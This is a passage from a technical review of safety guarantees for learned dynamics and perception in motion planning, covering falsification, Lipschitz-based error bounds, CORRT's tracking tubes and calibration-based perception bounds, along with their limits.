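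Shoouri and colleagues also checked the specification against two real flights, an airliner's landing in New York and a Cessna flight piloted by a co-author. Both broke the limits on forward speed. The researchers suspect measurement noise and note that their limits are rough estimates that pilots need not follow exactly. A simulated landing that violates the specification is therefore not necessarily dangerous.

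### What an unsuccessful search proves

A failure found by a search proves that the modelled system can violate its specification, and anyone with the model can check this by running the scenario again. The check is worth doing, because the organisers of the yearly competition for falsification tools could not confirm some of the reported failures (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). One tool sampled the signals only at intervals and missed what happened in between.

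Finding no failure is much weaker evidence. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a neural network has to keep a levitating magnet close to a changing target position. With a tolerance of about 3%, random testing found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 39 simulations. With a tolerance of about 4%, random testing and two of the search tools each found no violations in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. Another tool, ForeSee, found violations in nine of its ten trials, so an engineer who had used only the other methods could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the controller was safe.

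The random trials do support a statistical claim. If 15,000 independent random simulations produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 5,000 such simulations would fail. This covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and it is compatible with the violations ForeSee found. After only five random simulations without a failure, as many as Breach tried per range in the landing study, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

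Some tools, including Part-X in the report by Khandait and colleagues, give a probability directly. Part-X divides the input space into regions and uses a statistical model to estimate where failures remain. Its guarantee assumes that the margin by which the system meets its specification varies continuously within small regions.

A search can prove that there are no failures only if it is exhaustive, in which case it amounts to verification. Yang and Ozay say that their algorithm can miss failures, and that most verification problems with continuous states are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

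## Bounding the error of learned perception and learned dynamics

Data shows the error only at the points where it was measured. To use a data-based error bound, the engineer needs a way to extend it to the points in between and a rule for how far from the data it still holds.

### Learned dynamics and the trusted domain

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), Knuth, Chou and colleagues, including Ozay and the roboticist Dmitry Berenson, bound the error of a neural network that replaces the plant's equations. The journal version came out in July 2021, followed by a one-page *Correction to "Planning With Learned Dynamics"* in 2022. The description below follows the paper's latest version.

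Let *f* be the true plant and *g* the learned model. Both take a state and a command and return the next state. The training data record what the plant did, so the error *f* − *g* is known at every training point. A Lipschitz constant *L* of this error limits how fast it can change. If a new state and command lie within a distance *r* of some training point, the error there is at most

$$\varepsilon = L r + e_T$$

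where *e*_T is the largest training error. The trusted domain consists of all points within *r* of a training point. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, *r* = 0.363, *L* = 0.192 and *e*_T = 0.116, so the model is off by at most 0.186 anywhere in the domain. The method leaves out training points with unusually large errors, which makes the domain smaller but the bound tighter.

Nobody can calculate *L* because *f* is unknown, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. They take the largest slope in each of many batches and fit a Weibull distribution to these maxima. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the end point of that distribution is the largest possible slope. They add a margin so that the estimate exceeds *L* with a chosen probability, and check the fit with a statistical test. The test can reject a bad fit,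 but passing it is weak evidence that the fit is right beyond the steepest slope in the sample.

The planner builds a trajectory with the learned model. It accepts a step only if the planned state and command lie at least ε inside the trusted domain and no obstacle is within ε of the planned state. After one step, the real plant is at most ε away from the plan. The controller then looks for a command that, according to *g*, leads from the actual state to the next planned one. If such a command exists at every step, the errors do not add up, and the plant stays within ε of the plan until it reaches the goal.

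The proof seems to be missing a condition. The bound ε applies only if the actual state and the *corrected* command together lie in the trusted domain. The planner checks a ball of radius ε around the planned state and command, but correcting the command can move the pair out of that ball. This caused no apparent trouble in the experiments. On a test system with two state variables, the worst tracking error in 70 runs was 0.199, just under the guaranteed 0.215. On a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the worst error was about 0.01 against a bound of 0.134, and the drone never hit an obstacle in 500 runs. When a planner used the same kind of learned model without these checks, the quadrotor missed its plans by 10.6 units on average.

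Knuth and colleagues set the probability that each of three estimated Lipschitz constants is high enough at 97.5%, which gives about 93% for all three together. The guarantee covers either every plan or none, depending on whether all three estimates are high enough, so the 93% is not a success rate per flight.

### Tracking with fewer commands than states

The one-step correction requires at least as many commands as state variables. The simulated quadrotor had six of each, but a real quadrotor has only four rotors to command. A car with a position, a heading and a speed has four state variables and two commands, so it cannot return to its plan in one step.

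Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, dropped this requirement by using contraction. A controller contracts if the distance *d* between the actual and the planned state shrinks at some rate λ whenever nothing disturbs the plant. With a disturbance that can push the two apart at a speed of at most *b*, the distance satisfies

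$$\dot d \le -\lambda d + b$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The distance therefore settles at or below *b*/λ. The set of states within this distance of the plan is the tracking tube, and the plan is safe if the tube contains no obstacle. The distance comes from a metric, which can give more weight to some directions than to others. A car that is a metre to the side of its path needs longer to recover than one that is a metre behind schedule, and a good metric reflects this.

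The 2021 method learns the plant model from data and uses a learned metric. Its bound on the model error varies from place to place, so the tube can be narrow where the model is accurate. The guarantee still depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant and a trusted domain around the training data.

### Planning from camera images

The methods so far assume that the controller knows the state exactly. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) drop that assumption and use a camera and a neural network instead. Unlike the two earlier methods, their planner, CORRT, requires the plant's equations, apart from a bounded disturbance. Only the perception is learned.

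In their main example, a car drives past five obstacles with a front camera that records colour and depth in 48 by 48 pixels, or 9,216 numbers per image. A network trained on 250,000 images recovers the car's position and heading, but not its speed, which a single image does not show. An observer estimates the speed from how the position readings change over time. The observer is a simulation of the car that receives the same commands as the real one and continually shifts its state a little towards the network's output.

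CORRT can bound the perception error in three ways:

- A single number covers the whole trusted domain. This is simple, but one region with large errors makes the bound loose everywhere. The quadrotor experiment used it, with a bound of 0.008.
- A local bound starts from the training points near the plan. It adds the Lipschitz constant of the error times the distance to such a point, plus the same constant times the width of the tracking tube. It is tight for narrow tubes, and the robot arm experiment used it.
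- A buffered bound takes the largest training error inside the tube and adds a fixed amount, the Lipschitz constant times the radius of the largest gap in the data. For the car, this amount is 0.024 × 0.69, or about 0.017. It suits wide tubes because it does not grow in proportion to their width.

The perception error first affects the estimate and then the car. Let *d*_e be the distance between the true and the estimated state, and *d*_c the distance between the true and the planned state. The observer contracts at rate λ_e and the controller at rate λ_c:

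$$\dot d_e \le -\lambda_e d_e + b_e$$

$$\dot d_c \le -\lambda_c d_c + L d_e + b_c$$

Here *b*_e adds up the effects of the disturbance, the image noise and the perception error, while *b*_c covers the disturbance alone. *L* bounds how much a wrong estimate can harm the control. Since many commands would make the car converge, *L* measures only the difference between the command sent and the nearest command that would have worked from the true state. The tubes are therefore much narrower than they would be if *L* measured the difference from the command the controller would have chosen from the true state.

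In the long run the bounds settle at

$$d_e = \frac{b_e}{\lambda_e}, \qquad d_c = \frac{L\,b_e/\lambda_e + b_c}{\lambda_c}$$

For the car, λ_c = 2.5, λ_e = 0.6 and *L* = 3.28. If worse perception raises *b*_e by 0.01, the bound on *d*_e grows by 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017, and the bound on *d*_c grows by 3.28 × 0.017/2.5, or about 0.022. The slow observer is the weak point because it amplifies every error before the controller can react.

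The tubes are wide even with perfect perception. The disturbance of up to 0.05 alone contributes 0.117 to *b*_e and 0.05 to *b*_c, so *d*_c can settle at 0.275. In the direction the metric weights least, that is about one unit of ordinary distance, on a course 13.5 units long and 5 wide.

The local error bound adds a term *k d*_c to the first inequality, because a wider tube allows a larger perception error, which widens the tube further. The bounds then settle only if *Lk* is less than λ_cλ_e. With the car's constants, *k* would have to be below about 0.46.

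The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the start. It picks a point on the tree, tries a random command for a random time, and calculates both tubes along the new piece. It keeps the piece only if:

1. both tubes stay within the widths for which the estimate of *L* is valid;
2. the tracking tube contains no obstacle and stays where the controller contracts and the perception network has training data;
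3. every estimate the observer could produce stays where the observer and the controller work.

The search ends when the whole tracking tube lies inside the goal. It ran before the vehicle moved and took 2.5 minutes on average for the car and six minutes for the quadrotor.

### The simulations

Chou and colleagues compared CORRT with two other planners, one that ignores the trusted domain and one that assumes the controller knows the true state. The table gives the number of trials in which the system left its tracking tube and, after the slash, the number in which the estimate left its own tube.

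| Planner | Car (150 trials) | Quadrotor (150 trials) | Arm (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRT | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ignores the trusted domain | 90 / 101 | 61 / 76 | 0 / 44 |
| Assumes perfect state knowledge | 60 / none computed | 142 / none computed | not tested |

A vehicle that leaves a tube does not always crash, and the paper shows examples of crashes but does not report how many occurred. In these examples, the plan leads the vehicle to a place where the network has no training images, the estimate drifts, and the controller steers by the wrong estimate.

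The robot arm held a rubber duck and had to determine the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians from camera images. With CORRT it succeeded in all 100 trials, because the planner moved the arm to where the perception error was small. When the arm stayed still for the same length of time, it succeeded in 7. When the planner ignored the trusted domain, it succeeded in 79, and in one of the failures the duck moved out of the camera's view.

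On average, CORRT reduced the car's tracking error to 17.5% of its initial value and its estimation error to 3.2%. These are good results, but 150 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% at 95% confidence. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, with images from the same renderer that produced the training data.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem behind CORRT guarantees that the vehicle reaches the goal safely if the estimated constants are valid. The constants come from the extreme value method described above, and Chou and colleagues state that its confidence level holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The car requires four constants, each estimated at 97.5% confidence, so the overall confidence would be about 90% even with infinite data. With finite data, the real figure falls short of that by an unknown amount.

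The effect of the finite sample depends on how densely it covers the domain. The car's images vary in eight dimensions, which describe its position, its heading and the locations of the five obstacles. On a regular grid, 250,000 points would give fewer than five values per dimension. If the network makes large errors in a small region between these points, the sampled slopes may not reflect them. The bound on a perception network is therefore much weaker evidence than the verified range that GUARDIAN, the filter for a taxiing aircraft, computes for each image. However, GUARDIAN also needs a data-based bound for clean inputs.

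CORRT also assumes noiseless training data. If noise gave two identical states different errors, the slope between them would be infinite and the Lipschitz estimate would fail. CORRT allows a little noise at runtime. In the car experiment, this noise affected only the depth readings, and its Euclidean norm was at most 0.25, or about 0.005 per pixel if spread evenly over the 2,304 depth pixels. The quadrotor and arm experiments used noiseless images.

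The environment has to be known as well. The network takes the obstacles' positions as input, and these must lie within the ranges covered in training. A new building or different lighting is outside the trusted domain, and the planner's checks would not detect the change in lighting. Chou and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest combining simulated images with a small set of labelled real ones.

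### Average errors and the need for data

A learned estimator can perform very well without a bound of this kind. In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), Balim, Du and colleagues, including Ozay, trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) on data from many different plants. The transformer then predicted the outputs of new plants from their past outputs, without their equations. On linear plants it matched the Kalman filter, which is optimal but requires the equations. It also gave promising results on a simulated quadrotor with unknown parameters. CORRT's observer could not work without the equations, since it relies on the plant's model.

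Balim and colleagues also prove how much training data the transformer needs to reach a given excess risk, meaning its average error beyond that of the best predictor. A bound on average error is not enough for a tracking tube, because *b*_e has to cover the largest error in the tube, and an average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1 on every hundredth input. Balim and colleagues found two classes of problems on which the transformer's performance degrades, and they urge caution about using transformers for control.

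For some plants, the obstacle is collecting enough data. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) gives an example of two linear plants that differ only in the sign of one number. The command can influence an important state variable only through another one, and the sign determines the direction of that influence. Feedback that stabilises one plant does not stabilise the other, so the learner has to find out the sign. In plants with long chains of such indirect influence, the number of samples needed to do this can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

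*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) relates such exponential growth to co-stabilisability, which is whether one controller can stabilise several plants. The learner does not need to identify the real plant if one controller stabilises every plant that fits the data. If no such controller exists, even a small remaining uncertainty prevents success. The result holds for every learning algorithm, so a larger network would not help.

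The hardness results are consistent with the guarantees for learned dynamics because they concern noisy data from a single trajectory. Knuth and colleagues assume a plant without noise, from which they can take independent samples anywhere in the region of interest. If such a plant is linear, with *n* state variables and *m* commands, then *n* + *m* well-chosen samples determine its equations exactly. On a real machine, with noise and limited freedom to experiment, the exponential cases are harder to rule out.

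### Bounds fitted directly to measured errors

Two papers from 2026, neither by Ozay, avoid estimating Lipschitz constants. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan, Glen Chou and colleagues start from a large pretrained vision network and learn to compress its output into a few numbers that matter for control. They then measure the errors on a set of calibration images and fit a polynomial that lies above most of the errors. Noise in the data simply raises the polynomial, and a new environment requires refitting the polynomial but not retraining the network.

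With 50 calibration images, the fitted bound covered the error at 91.4% of 500 random test states, and with 500 images it covered 99%. The safety proof assumes 100% coverage. If the error exceeds the bound at 1% of states, independently at each step, it will do so at least once in about a quarter of 30-step drives. Only 1.6% of 750 simulated drives through a partly hidden car park violated a constraint, so most such errors probably did no harm. The rate was 6.5% for a controller that planned as if its observations were perfect. Leeman and colleagues also tested the method in an office on a real wheeled robot, which stayed inside its tubes in all three runs. They note that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data, and that Lipschitz bounds can be rigorous but are often too conservative for planning.

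Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the perception module and the controller unchanged. They train a second network to map the module's reading to a set of states that could have produced it. The controller receives the riskiest of these states that still lies in a controlled invariant set. For a car, this might be the state closest to the vehicle in front. The proof requires that any command safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, much as GUARDIAN assumes that one direction of control is safer throughout its box.

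Miao and colleagues included bad weather in their data, which loosens CORRT's assumption of a known environment. They simulated a car following another vehicle and keeping its lane in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, and chose five of the six weather conditions for their severity. The car was safe in all 54 cases with perfect perception, but unsafe in 45 with two standard vision networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 cases safe and added 2.8% to the driving time.

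In the remaining 12 cases, the true state was at some point outside the set that the second network returned. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%. No onboard system can detect a miss when it happens, because that would require knowing the true state.
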